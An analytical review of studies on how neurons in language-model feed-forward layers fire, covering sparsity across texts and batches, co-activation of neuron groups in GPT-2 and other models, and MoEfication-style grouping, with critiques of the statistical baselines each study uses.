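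Reuse within texts can't be the whole explanation. If all neurons in the fifth layer had the same 50.7% chance of being active in any given sequence, independently of the other sequences, only about 0.001% would be unused after 16 sequences, but 13.9% were. Under the same assumption, 87.5% of first-layer neurons would be active somewhere in the batch, but only 13.3% were. In both layers, some neurons must therefore be consistently more likely to be active than others.

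In the first layer, those differences explain nearly all of the repeated firing. Most of the layer's neurons switched off during training, and an average sequence activates 92% of the neurons that are active anywhere in the batch, so different texts use almost the same neurons.

In the fifth layer, an average sequence activates only 59% of the neurons active in the batch. This could be because different texts use different neurons, or because the batch has 16 times as many tokens, which gives rarely active neurons more chances to fire. To separate these explanations, a researcher could take 32 random tokens from each of the 16 sequences, 512 in total, and count the neurons active on at least one of them. If this mixed sample activated clearly more than 50.7% of neurons, activity would be concentrated within texts or in runs of neighbouring tokens.

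Wild and Anderson report a correlation of −0.15 between a layer's neuron use per token and per batch, which they call moderate. With only six layers, this is indistinguishable from zero. The pattern is clearer when the first layer is excluded. Among the other five, the two layers with the fewest active neurons per token have the most active neurons per batch.

#### How often neurons fire within a sequence

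Wild and Anderson also calculated the share of tokens in a sequence that each neuron was active on, counting only neurons that were active at least once in that sequence. In the fifth layer, for example, half of these neurons were active on no more than 0.5% of tokens, which is two or three tokens out of 512.

| Layer | Mean | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34.6% | 13.5% | 59.2% | 94.6% |
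| Second | 9.6% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 40.0% |
| Third | 12.1% | 1.6% | 5.9% | 51.1% |
| Fourth | 11.8% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 35.2% |
| Fifth | 5.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Last | 5.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few neurons are active very often. In the fifth layer, the most active tenth must be active on at least 40% of tokens on average for the mean to reach 5.1%. These neurons make up about 5% of the whole layer but account for roughly 80% of its activity.

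A layer whose neurons fire at fixed rates, with no tendency to reuse neurons within a text, can closely reproduce the fifth layer's figures. In one such layer, 5% of neurons are each active on 46% of tokens, 10% on 1.5%, 30% on 0.4%, 42% on 0.05% and the remaining 13% never, and each neuron fires independently from token to token.

| Measure | Hypothetical layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Active on one token | 2.6% | 2.6% |
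| Active in 512 tokens | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| Active in 8,192 tokens | 86.3% | 86.1% |
| Median use within a sequence | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 75th percentile | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 90th percentile | about 3% | 3.7% |

The close match means that these measurements are compatible with no text-specific reuse at all. It doesn't establish that the real layer has fixed rates, because a close match is easy to get with so many adjustable groups. Wild and Anderson could settle the question with an own-rate baseline, by shuffling each neuron's activity over all 8,192 tokens and recounting how many neurons are active in each block of 512.

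Wild and Anderson interpret the percentiles as differences in how layers represent information. At one extreme, every token would use the same neurons and differ only in the size of their activations. At the other, each neuron would be either on or off, and the set of active neurons would identify the token. They place the first layer nearer to the shared set and the last two nearer to the on-off code. But the very active neurons in the fifth layer don't fit an on-off code well, since they supply most of that layer's activity. During training, the number of neurons in use in the first layer fell sharply, and the remaining ones became active on a growing share of each sequence, while in the other layers the typical neuron became active less often.

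### Batches of unrelated texts

Systems that serve many users usually generate the next token for several texts at once. They can then skip a neuron only if it is silent on the current token of every text, so they must compute the union of the neurons active across the texts. In *Polar Sparsity* (2025), Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues measured this union in OPT models on WikiText passages. It grew with the number of texts and became large in the later layers of OPT-66B. In the early layers it stayed small even for large batches, which they attribute to those layers' low activation rate of under 1% per token.

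A low firing rate alone keeps the union of active neurons small only when there are few texts. If every neuron fired at the same 1% rate, the union would cover 47% of neurons for 64 texts and over 99% for 512.

If each token comes from an unrelated text, reuse within a text can't affect the union of active neurons. Its expected size for $B$ texts equals the own-rate baseline for $B$ tokens. Shrestha and colleagues have therefore measured something very close to this baseline, without calculating it from individual rates. Comparing the union over 150 unrelated texts with the union over 150 tokens of one text, in the same model, would show directly how much neurons are reused within a text. The comparison would need tokens from similar positions, because some OPT neurons respond to position.

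To check whether the unused neurons in the early layers were dead, Shrestha and colleagues simulated a batch of 10,000 samples. Nearly all the neurons became active, so they concluded that the neurons weren't dead. But in 2023, Voita and colleagues found that over 70% of neurons were dead in some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, based on more than 20 million tokens. If both findings apply to the same model, they are hard to reconcile, because neurons that are silent on 20 million varied tokens should rarely fire in a much smaller sample.

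A version of Llama 2 7B with ReLU lost its sparsity much faster as batches grew, and its early layers had no advantage over later ones. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the retraining after the switch to ReLU was too short for stable patterns to form. A higher activation rate would also make sparsity fall faster. If 38% of neurons were active per token, as in the original Llama 7B after Mirzadeh and colleagues converted it to ReLU, the equal-rate baseline predicts that eight texts would together activate 98% of neurons. Comparing each model with the equal-rate baseline for its own activation rate would show whether the difference comes from how often neurons fire or from how unequal their rates are.

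### Whether different texts use different neurons

Comparing the most active neurons in different texts is a more direct way to look for text-specific activity. Dong, Chen and Chi did this in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* (2024) for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which have gated layers without exact zeros. They divided each token's activations by the length of its activation vector so that tokens with large values overall didn't dominate. They then ranked the neurons by the combined size of their activations over the text. Within a text, many of the same neurons had relatively large activations on token after token, a pattern they call flocking.

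The top-ranked sets from different texts overlapped little in most layers, unless the sets were large. Overlap was measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 20% of neurons have a similarity of about 0.11, and two of 50% have about 0.33.

The low overlap is evidence that texts differ in which neurons they activate most, because if each neuron fired at a fixed rate across texts, the same neurons would tend to rank at the top. However, chance can also change the ranking, particularly among neurons with similar activity in a short text. One check would be to split each text in half. If the texts really differ, the top neurons from two halves of one text should overlap more than those from different texts. Dong and colleagues also observed flocking with randomised inputs,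 so coherent subject matter can't be its only cause.

More recent evidence also suggests that the most active neurons depend on the text. *CASS* (2026) selected the 20% of neurons that contributed most to each of several tasks in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found consistently low overlap between tasks across many of the model's 28 layers. Tasks differ in vocabulary and format as well as subject, so the low overlap doesn't identify what the neurons respond to.

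Dong and colleagues used flocking to choose which half of the neurons to keep during generation, based on their activity on the prompt. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, Llama 2 7B scored 77.2 with this method, compared with 77.4 with all its neurons. Choosing neurons by the size of their weights reduced the score to 56.6. As in the weight-reuse test, a fairer control would keep the neurons that are most active across many other texts. Any advantage of prompt-based selection over that control would come from the particular text.

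### Neighbouring tokens and drift

Reuse may also depend on how far apart two tokens are. In 2025, *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* compared the neurons active for tokens at different distances in LLaMA-13B and Falcon-40B. The similarity between active neurons was over 90% for neighbouring tokens, fell to about 70% for tokens more than 10 apart, and hardly changed beyond 25. The paper attributes this to neighbouring tokens having similar meanings.

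The drop in similarity from 90% to 70% as tokens get farther apart is good evidence of short-range reuse, because similarity would be the same at every distance if each neuron fired at a fixed rate. The remaining 70% is harder to interpret. If similarity means the share of neurons in the same state, active or silent, two tokens with 18% of neurons active would agree on 70% of them by chance. Comparing tokens from different texts could provide a baseline for the similarity expected from each neuron's overall firing rate. Any additional similarity between distant tokens in the same text would be due to the text.

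In the same study, about 52% of initially hot neurons in LLaMA2-70B changed their activity. The paper's system tracks such changes by giving every neuron a counter from 0 to 15, which rises by 4 when the neuron is active and falls by 1 when it is silent. A value above 10 marks the neuron as hot. If a neuron fires at a fixed rate of 20%, the expected rise and fall are equal, so its counter would wander and could cross the cut-off repeatedly, making the neuron seem to switch between hot and cold although its rate never changed. A baseline in which each neuron fires at its own constant rate would show how much of the 52% to expect by chance.

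The counters, combined with information about the previous layer, predicted activity with 98% accuracy. But if 10% of neurons are active, always predicting "silent" is 90% accurate. A predictor using only each neuron's fixed firing rate would be a better comparison.

Drift matters more when a model generates a long answer. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) examines models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, including versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. Dong and colleagues' method performed worse on these tasks because it keeps the neurons chosen from the prompt throughout the answer. Kim and colleagues instead update the selection every 20 tokens. They also record each neuron's highest score so far, which allows a neuron that was important earlier to be selected again.

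They chose 20 tokens because it was the median gap between firings of important neurons, which they describe as firing periodically. But a neuron with an independent 3.4% chance of firing on each token also has a median gap of 20. About one in eight of its gaps would be four tokens or shorter, and one in twenty would be longer than 86. If a neuron were periodic, most of its gaps would be close to 20. Comparing the measured gaps with those of a neuron that fires independently at the same rate would show whether the firing is periodic or just frequent.

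## Measuring which neurons fire together on the same token

Researchers who measure co-activation usually start with a small set of neurons that share a known property, such as a strong effect on rare words. They then test whether those neurons fire together more or less often than chance would predict, or than other neurons do. The results range from neurons that clearly fire together less often than expected to groups that are hard to tell apart from random ones. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers chose the neurons and the comparison.

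### A neuron that fires when seven others are silent

The clearest association is in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the model's last layer, which has 3,072 GELU neurons. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* measured activity there on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, counting a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.1. The paper fitted the best linear approximation to the layer's output and ranked tokens by how far the true output departed from it. It then selected eight neurons whose firing rates differed greatly between the 25% of tokens with the smallest departure and the 5% with the largest. Seven of them fired on 75–99% of tokens in the first group but only 16–26% in the second, while neuron 2123's rate rose from 0.4% to 80.7%.

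The paper describes neuron 2123 as 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the other seven. Exclusivity is the share of tokens that activate only one of two neurons, out of all the tokens that activate at least one:

$$E_{ij}=1-\frac{r_{ij}}{r_i+r_j-r_{ij}}.$$

This measure depends heavily on firing rates. Neuron 2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2 on 78.3%, so their exclusivity would be 89% if they fired independently. Even if neuron 2 fired every time neuron 2123 did, it would still be 86%. The paper's counts also give the lift and correlation of each pair, which are easier to interpret.

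| Usually-on neuron | Firing rate | Exclusivity if independent | Measured exclusivity | Lift | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.3% | 89.0% | 95.7% | 0.41 | −0.40 |
| 2361 | 72.1% | 89.2% | 94.5% | 0.54 | −0.27 |
| 2460 | 79.0% | 89.0% | 96.8% | 0.32 | −0.47 |
| 2928 | 87.2% | 88.9% | 96.0% | 0.38 | −0.57 |
| 1831 | 69.3% | 89.2% | 97.8% | 0.22 | −0.42 |
| 1245 | 79.1% | 89.0% | 97.2% | 0.28 | −0.50 |
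| 2600 | 56.8% | 89.6% | 92.8% | 0.71 | −0.12 |

With half a million tokens, the negative association is far too large to be chance. But it is moderate in most pairs and weak in the pair with neuron 2600, even though that pair's exclusivity of 92.8% is almost as high as the others'.

A comparison with random neurons also suggests that exclusivity is a poor measure. Of 1,000 random sets of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one, 220 had a higher average exclusivity than the real set's 95.8%. The comparison somewhat favored the random sets, because the rarely active neurons fired on only 1% to 10% of tokens. A neuron that fires on 4% of tokens, independently of the others, would have an exclusivity of about 96%.

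Better evidence is that neuron 2123 fires less often with each additional usually-on neuron that is active. Its firing rate falls by about 94 percentage points in total as the number of active usually-on neurons rises from zero to seven. The largest range in any of the random sets was 53.5 percentage points. However, the eight neurons were selected because they respond in opposite directions to the same property of tokens, which makes a negative association almost certain, while the random sets were selected only by firing rate. A closer control would use neurons that respond in opposite directions to some other property, such as whether a token begins a word.

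The seven usually-on neurons also tend to be active or silent together. If they fired independently at their own rates, all seven would be silent on about 23 of the 500,000 tokens. They were all silent on 11,358, about 500 times as many. All seven were active on 25.9% of tokens, compared with 12.1% under independence.

The type of token is a more likely explanation for this joint silence than a fall in activity across the whole layer. Such a fall could silence the neurons together, but it wouldn't explain why neuron 2123 becomes more active at the same time. The most common tokens when neuron 2123 fires are function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma. Shuffling activity within one token type would test whether token type explains the pattern.

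It is unclear whether larger models have a similar arrangement. The paper reports none in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but it covers only the neurons with the same index numbers as those in GPT-2 Small. The models were trained separately, so neuron 2123 in the larger models does not correspond to neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small.

#### A group that almost always fires together

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, studied the same layer on tokens that strongly activate neuron 2123. Each of five core neurons, including 2123, fired on between 90% and 100% of those tokens. For each pair of these neurons, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of tokens that activate them was between 0.91 and 0.998.

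Two independent neurons that each fire on a fraction $r$ of tokens have an expected similarity of $r/(2-r)$. This is about 0.90 at a rate of 95%, the example Balogh gives, and 0.998 at 99.9%. The paper gives the five neurons' rates only as a range, so even the highest similarity could be close to what independent neurons would produce.

Balogh also searched the other layers, found no similarity above 0.384, and concluded that this kind of structure appears only in the last layer. But the automatic search found no similarity above 0.123 in the last layer, layer 11, so it missed the five core neurons there and could have missed similar groups in other layers.

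The two papers also report different firing rates for neuron 2123. Its activation exceeds 1.0 on 6.2% of tokens in the first paper and 11.3% in the second, although both used about half a million tokens from the same dataset. This difference affects any estimate of how often the neuron would fire on the same token as another by chance.

### Clusters among neurons that affect rare words

An algorithm can also search for groups of neurons. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) applied this approach to neurons with an unusually large effect on the prediction of rare tokens. To find these neurons, Liu replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the change in the model's loss. In the last feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M, about 15 to 20 neurons affected rare tokens more than the general trend predicted.

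Liu then calculated the correlations between these neurons over 1,000 contexts, discarded those between −0.1 and 0.1, and ran an algorithm that divides neurons into communities so as to maximise modularity. In its basic form, modularity is

$$Q=\frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_i k_j}{2W}\right)\delta_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the sum of neuron $i$'s associations, and $W$ is the sum over all pairs. The last factor, $\delta_{ij}$, is 1 if the two neurons are in the same community and 0 otherwise. Two equal groups with no associations between them would have a modularity of 0.5. Liu used a version that treats positive and negative correlations separately.

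Liu analysed influential excitatory and inhibitory neurons separately. The two groups had modularities of 0.03 and 0.05 in Pythia-410M, where random groups of neurons averaged 0.04, and 0.07 and 0.11 in GPT-2 XL, where random groups averaged 0.09. None of the differences was close to statistical significance.

This is a fair test of whether the influential neurons divide into subgroups more than other neurons do, but it doesn't test independence, because the random groups came from the same trained layer and may have been correlated themselves. The cut-off of 0.1 also removes weak correlations that can matter together. In the retinal recordings of Schneidman and colleagues, it would have removed at least 90% of pairs, even though the cells' joint activity was very far from independent.

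Modularity also can't show whether the influential neurons together form a single module. If they all fired together as one tight group, the best division would leave them undivided, which gives a modularity of exactly zero. To test for such a module, a researcher would need to compare the correlations among these neurons with their correlations to the rest of the layer.

#### A second study with mixed results

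Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, ran a similar test on about 1% of the neurons in the last layer, using mutual information instead of correlation. They also measured effective dimension, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a group's activations. Principal components are uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much variance each accounts for. The table gives effective dimension as a share of the number of neurons.

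| Model | Modularity, influential neurons | Modularity, random neurons | Dimension, influential neurons | Dimension, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

(The paper's text gives different sizes for the first two Pythia models.) Liu and colleagues conclude that the influential neurons don't form clusters, because the modularity difference was statistically significant only in Pythia 2.8B. But modularity was higher than in random groups in all five models, and about twice as high in the Pythia models. If higher and lower modularity were equally likely in each model, all five would differ in the same direction one time in 16. Models in the same family share training data, so they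 aren't fully independent tests, but the result is better described as weak evidence of clustering than as evidence against it.

Both studies include GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), but the first found no sign of extra clustering in it and the second found some. The studies chose their neurons and measured association differently, so the conclusion may depend on the method.

Liu and colleagues interpret the lower effective dimension as a sign that the neurons activate together. Correlation does lower the effective dimension, but so do unequal variances, even when the neurons are uncorrelated. For example, if half of 100 uncorrelated neurons have a variance of 1 and the other half have a variance of 0.1, then 73 components account for 95% of the total variance. The ratio of components to neurons is 0.73, about the same as for the influential neurons in Pythia 2.8B. Rescaling every neuron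 to the same variance before counting components would remove this effect.

### Neurons that respond to the same semantic role

If neurons with related functions fire together, neurons that respond to the same semantic role, such as the agent of an action or the time it happens, should be more correlated than others. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested this in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. They trained four small GPT-style models on Wikipedia text. The models had two to eight layers and 0.4 to 57 million parameters, excluding embeddings.

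They took the five neurons with the largest weights in each principal component that separated the roles, up to 20 neurons per layer. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of these neurons over a set of example sentences.

Pairs with the same role had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for pairs with different roles. The correlations in each group had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4, so the two distributions overlapped heavily. If both were normal with a standard deviation of 0.35, a random same-role pair would be more correlated than a random different-role pair only 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the distributions were identical.

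The gap between the two averages tended to grow with depth. Griffiths and Musolesi fitted it with the curve

$$\Delta\rho(l)=0.29\left(\frac{l}{L}\right)^{1.31},$$

where $l$ is the layer and $L$ the number of layers. This gives a gap of about 0.05 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.12 halfway and 0.29 in the last layer. The curve accounts for about half of the variation between layers ($R^2=0.53$), and the uncertainty in the exponent is large, at ±0.51.

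The way Griffiths and Musolesi selected the neurons probably explains part of the gap. A principal component is a direction in which many activations vary together, so neurons with large weights in the same component tend to be correlated, whatever that component represents. Neurons with the same role are likely to come from the same components. Comparing the result with neurons from components that don't separate the roles could test this explanation.

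### Firing together and working together

Neurons that fire together don't necessarily depend on each other, and the model may not need them. In GPT-2 Small, zeroing neuron 2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, even though its activity predicts that of the other seven neurons well. When Griffiths and Musolesi removed the neurons selective for agents from their largest model before fine-tuning it, its score on identifying agents rose by 14.4 points. That figure comes from a single training run, but the benefit of these neurons also shrank as model size increased in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, where they repeated the test five times.

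Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026), in *Hedonic Neurons*, looked for groups whose members affect the model's output jointly. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B after fine-tuning them for search tasks, the main one being to score how relevant a document is to a query. Let $\ell$ be the model's score, and $\ell_{-i}$ the score when neuron $i$ has its original weights from before fine-tuning. The interaction between two neurons is

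$$\ell-\ell_{-i}-\ell_{-j}+\ell_{-ij}.$$

If the score is 1 with both neurons and 0 otherwise, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either neuron alone is enough for a score of 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the neurons duplicate each other.

Chowdhury and colleagues used two pairwise measures to build groups of neurons, which they call coalitions. One is this interaction, and the other is the correlation between the neurons' activations, multiplied by a factor that is larger when their output weights point in different directions. Their algorithm comes from the theory of hedonic games, which studies how players divide into groups. It scores each neuron's place in a group by its three strongest pairwise values there, then searches for a division in which few alternative groups would give all their members higher scores.

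The table gives relevance-scoring results for the three models. The last column shows how much ranking quality drops when every neuron in a group is reset to its original weights. The fully fine-tuned models score about 0.75.

| How the groups were formed | Average interaction | Loss in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.02 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Clustering by similar activations | −0.19 to −0.13 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
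| Coalitions based on correlation and weights | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Coalitions based on interaction | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

Clusters of neurons with similar activations had negative interactions, so neurons that fire alike seem to duplicate each other rather than work together. However, Chowdhury and colleagues define $\ell$ as a linear function of the layer's output, which is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Under this definition, the effect of changing two neurons would always equal the sum of their separate effects, and every interaction would be zero. The reported values must therefore involve some nonlinear step that the definition leaves out, such as normalisation.

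The loss in ranking quality is better evidence because it doesn't rely on those values. By this test, clusters of similar neurons mattered only slightly more than random groups, and coalitions mattered several times as much. Co-activation alone was therefore a poor guide to which groups were important for the task. This result applies to what the neurons learned in fine-tuning, since the test leaves their original weights in place.

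#### Sets of neurons for patterns and topics

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, November 2026) reports a test of much larger sets of neurons. It covers abstract patterns that occur in many fields, such as a tipping point, and the topics in which they appear, such as ecology. For each pattern and topic, Nordfors identified a set of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons across all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, about 4% of the model's neurons. Nordfors then held one set at zero while the model read a text and named the text's pattern and topic.

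Silencing the tipping-point neurons stopped the model from identifying the tipping point in a text about an ecosystem's collapse, but it still named ecology as the subject. When the ecology neurons were silenced instead, the model identified the tipping point but got the subject wrong. Silencing an equal number of random neurons, or the set for a different pattern, left the answers unchanged. The second control is stronger because random neurons may already be less active on the text.

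Nordfors demonstrates the effect on 14 texts and describes the paper as a proof of existence, so it doesn't estimate how reliably the method works. Silencing the tipping-point neurons also did broader damage than the scores reflect. The model called the ecology text nonsense and gave its subject as "Ecological Nonsense", which counted as a correct topic.

The experiment doesn't measure co-activation directly. Neurons that respond to the same topic, like the two code neurons in the earlier example, can have a high lift for that reason alone. The paper doesn't state how Nordfors selected the neurons, so it is also hard to judge whether the selection favoured neurons that fire together.

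### What the studies correct for

How much each result shows about co-activation depends on whether the measure accounts for firing rates and for tokens that activate many neurons at once, and on whether the researchers chose the neurons beforehand.

| Study | Compared with | Firing rate | Token's overall activity | Neurons chosen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* | independence and random sets | corrected in the pair counts, not in exclusivity | not corrected | yes, for opposite shifts in firing rate |
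| Balogh | independence at an assumed rate | partly corrected | not corrected | yes, for firing with neuron 2123 |
| Liu | random neurons | corrected | not corrected | yes, for effect on rare tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | random neurons | corrected for modularity, not for dimension | not corrected | yes, for effect on rare tokens |
| Griffiths and Musolesi | pairs with different roles | corrected | not corrected | yes, for semantic role |
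| Chowdhury and colleagues | random groups and clusters | corrected in the correlation | not corrected | no, though they chose layers 7 to 14 |
| Nordfors | random and other sets | no pairwise measure | no pairwise measure | yes, by an undisclosed method |

"Corrected" here means that independent neurons would score zero on average whatever their rates, as they do with correlation and mutual information.

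None of the pairwise measures corrects for differences in overall activity between tokens. When many neurons become more or less active together from one token to the next, correlations rise for both same-role and different-role pairs. This affects the 0.14 gap that Griffiths and Musolesi found between the two averages less than it affects either average. It could account for all of their different-role average of 0.10.

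A count-preserving shuffle would control for overall activity directly, but none of the four studies (the two on rare tokens, the one on semantic roles and the first GPT-2 paper) uses one or fits a pairwise maximum-entropy model. The eight GPT-2 neurons would be a good place to start with such a model, because they have only 256 possible firing patterns and the paper recorded half a million tokens. The model would have 36 parameters and could show whether the associations between pairs are enough to explain why all seven usually-on neurons are silent together 500 times as often as they would be if they fired independently.

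### Strong associations in a layer of mostly unrelated pairs

The strong associations in GPT-2 Small and the weak or absent clustering in the rare-token studies can both be accurate, because they concern very different shares of a layer's neuron pairs. Eight neurons form 28 pairs, while a layer of 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million. If all 28 pairs had correlations of magnitude 0.5 and every other pair had a correlation of zero, the average magnitude over the whole layer would be 0.000003.

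Even a layer made up entirely of groups of correlated neurons would look almost unstructured in a random sample of pairs. Suppose a layer consists of about 300 groups of ten neurons, and each neuron correlates strongly with the other nine in its group and not at all with neurons outside it. Only 0.3% of all pairs would then belong to the same group. A random sample of 20 neurons has 190 pairs, of which an average of about 0.6 would come from the same group. Small random samples, like the control groups in Liu's study, are therefore nearly useless for detecting groups of this size.

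Selecting the highest correlations has the opposite effect and can make neurons look more correlated than they are. Even if all the neurons were independent, the largest correlation among 4.7 million pairs measured over 1,000 samples would typically be about 0.16. The GPT-2 result uses far too many tokens for chance to explain it, but the eight neurons were among the most extreme in their layer, so they are a poor guide to typical neurons.

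To describe the whole layer, a study would have to measure co-activation for every pair of neurons, or for a large random sample of pairs, and report the full distribution. The size of the distribution's upper tail and the number of neurons with which a typical neuron is strongly associated would be much more informative than the average over pairs.

### Superposition and features that occur together

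Theory gives a reason to expect some co-activation. Networks seem to represent more features (recognisable properties of the input) than they have neurons. They can do this through superposition, which spreads each feature over several neurons and uses each neuron for several features. Neurons that share a feature will then tend to fire together whenever it is present.

Suppose a feature occurs on 0.5% of tokens and always activates the same four neurons. Each of the four also fires independently on 2.5% of other tokens, because it takes part in other features. Every neuron then has a firing rate of about 3%, and each pair fires together on 0.56% of tokens, compared with the 0.09% expected if they fired independently. This gives a lift of 6.3 but a correlation of only 0.16. Because each neuron fires with different neurons for different features, the groups overlap, and an algorithm that puts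 every neuron into exactly one group would split many of these groups.

Early evidence for superposition in language models came from sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a feature using only a few neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues applied it to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature. More recent work suggests that features also commonly share neurons in the middle layers of large models. In Qwen3.8-27B, Nordfors found that very few neurons serve only one pattern or topic and that most contribute to several.

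Superposition doesn't easily explain how co-activation changes with depth. If combinations of neurons matter most in early layers, neurons that respond to the same feature should be most strongly associated there. But Griffiths and Musolesi found that the gap between same-role and different-role pairs grew towards the last layer, and the GPT-2 neurons are also in the last layer. These studies looked at particular functions in small models, so they may have missed stronger associations between early neurons that respond to something else, such as spelling or common phrases.

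Neurons could also fire together without sharing any feature, because features don't occur independently. The features that sparse autoencoders extract occur together more often than chance predicts. A passage about medicine, for instance, is likely to contain features for both patients and drugs, so even if each feature had its own neuron, the two neurons would have a high lift. Tokens with only one of the two features could separate the two explanations, because neurons that share that feature would still fire together on them, whereas neurons that represent the features separately would not.

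## Testing whether neurons that fire together can be grouped

If neurons fire in groups, dividing a layer by which neurons fire together should work better than dividing it at random. The neurons active on a token should be concentrated in a few groups, and the model should perform well with only those groups switched on. This test covers the whole layer rather than a few selected neurons, but it assigns every neuron to exactly one group, even if the real groups overlap.

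### How MoEfication divides a layer

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced MoEfication, a method that turns an ordinary feed-forward layer into a mixture of experts without changing its weights. Each expert is a group of 32 original neurons, so a T5-Large layer of 4,096 neurons becomes 128 experts.

The method first runs the fine-tuned model on its training examples and gives each pair of neurons a co-activation weight:

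$$w_{ij}=\sum_t a_{it}\,a_{jt}.$$

T5 uses ReLU, so a token adds to this sum only if both neurons are active on it.

A standard graph-partitioning algorithm then treats the neurons as points in a network, joined by links with these weights. It searches for equal-sized groups that minimize the total weight of the links between groups. It first merges strongly linked neurons into larger units, then splits the network in half and swaps units between the halves for as long as that lowers the total weight of the links between them. Seven rounds of halving produce 128 groups. The algorithm then undoes the merging and swaps individual neurons to improve the result.

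The last step is to choose which groups to use for each token. The ideal way is to compute every activation, add up the activations in each group and keep the groups with the largest totals. But this saves no computation, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network for each layer, called a router, that predicts the totals from the token's vector.

They compared the co-activation groups with random groups and with groups of neurons that have similar input weights. The table gives accuracy for T5-Large using 20% of its neurons on three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage.

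| Grouping | Choice of groups | Sentiment | Inference | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all neurons) | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 | 89.0 |
| Random | ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 | 87.7 |
| Similar weights | ideal | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| Co-activation | ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 88.7 |
| Random | router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 84.4 |
| Similar weights | router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 | 87.4 |
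| Co-activation | router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 87.3 |

With the router, the co-activation and weight-based groupings both beat the random one by about three points and scored nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that co-activation is the best basis for grouping overall, while Pei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that weight-based grouping had performed better. The router results don't clearly support either claim.

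With the ideal choice, random groups were only 1.3 points below the full model, because a 20% budget is large compared with the share of neurons that are active. On the inference task, T5-Large activated about 2.4% of its neurons on average, or 100 out of 4,096. Even if these were scattered at random, the 26 groups (out of 128) with the most active neurons would contain about 56 of them. The ideal choice also favours strongly active neurons, and models can often do without the weakly active ones. Accuracy is therefore only a rough measure of how well a partition captures co-activation.

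The three ways of grouping neurons differed more in accuracy when Zhang and colleagues chose groups by a cruder method, which represented each group by the input weights of one randomly chosen member. Average accuracy was then 69.5% for co-activation groups, 49.6% for weight-based groups and 43.8% for random groups. One member of a co-activation group therefore indicated fairly well whether the model needed the rest.

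The "random" groups were actually made by taking neurons in the order the model stores them. This order should be arbitrary, because shuffling a layer's neurons before training would give an equivalent model. But it gives only one partition, and comparing with many random ones would show how much the scores vary by chance.

### What the co-activation weight measures

MoEfication's weight isn't corrected for activation rate. If two neurons fire independently, and $\mu_i$ is neuron $i$'s average activation when it is active, the expected weight over $T$ tokens is

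$$T\,r_i r_j\,\mu_i\mu_j.$$

Suppose neurons have an activation of 1 whenever they fire, and the sample contains 10,000 tokens. Two independent neurons that each fire on 50% of tokens would have an expected weight of 2,500, while two that each fire on 3% of tokens and have a lift of 10 would have an expected weight of only 90. Doubling both neurons' activations also quadruples the weight. The partition will therefore tend to group hot neurons together even when they fire independently.

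Such a partition could beat random groups in a layer where all neurons fire independently. Suppose 820 of the 4,096 neurons produce 80% of the activity, and 100 neurons are active per token. Always keeping those 820 would cover an average of 80 active neurons per token, while keeping the best 20% of random groups would cover about 56. A partition based on each neuron's activation rate alone would be a better control than a random one. Subtracting the expected weight from each link, as modularity does in the community-detection studies, would also reduce the problem.

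T5-Small's uneven use of its groups suggests that activation rates do matter. Although 20% of groups were selected on each input, some were selected on more than 80% of inputs and others on less than 10%. Inputs that used the same rarely selected group were also more similar to one another than to inputs that used other groups. This suggests that those groups respond to particular kinds of input, although a single neuron would also tend to be active on similar inputs. Repeating the measurement with random groups would show how much of the similarity is due to the grouping.

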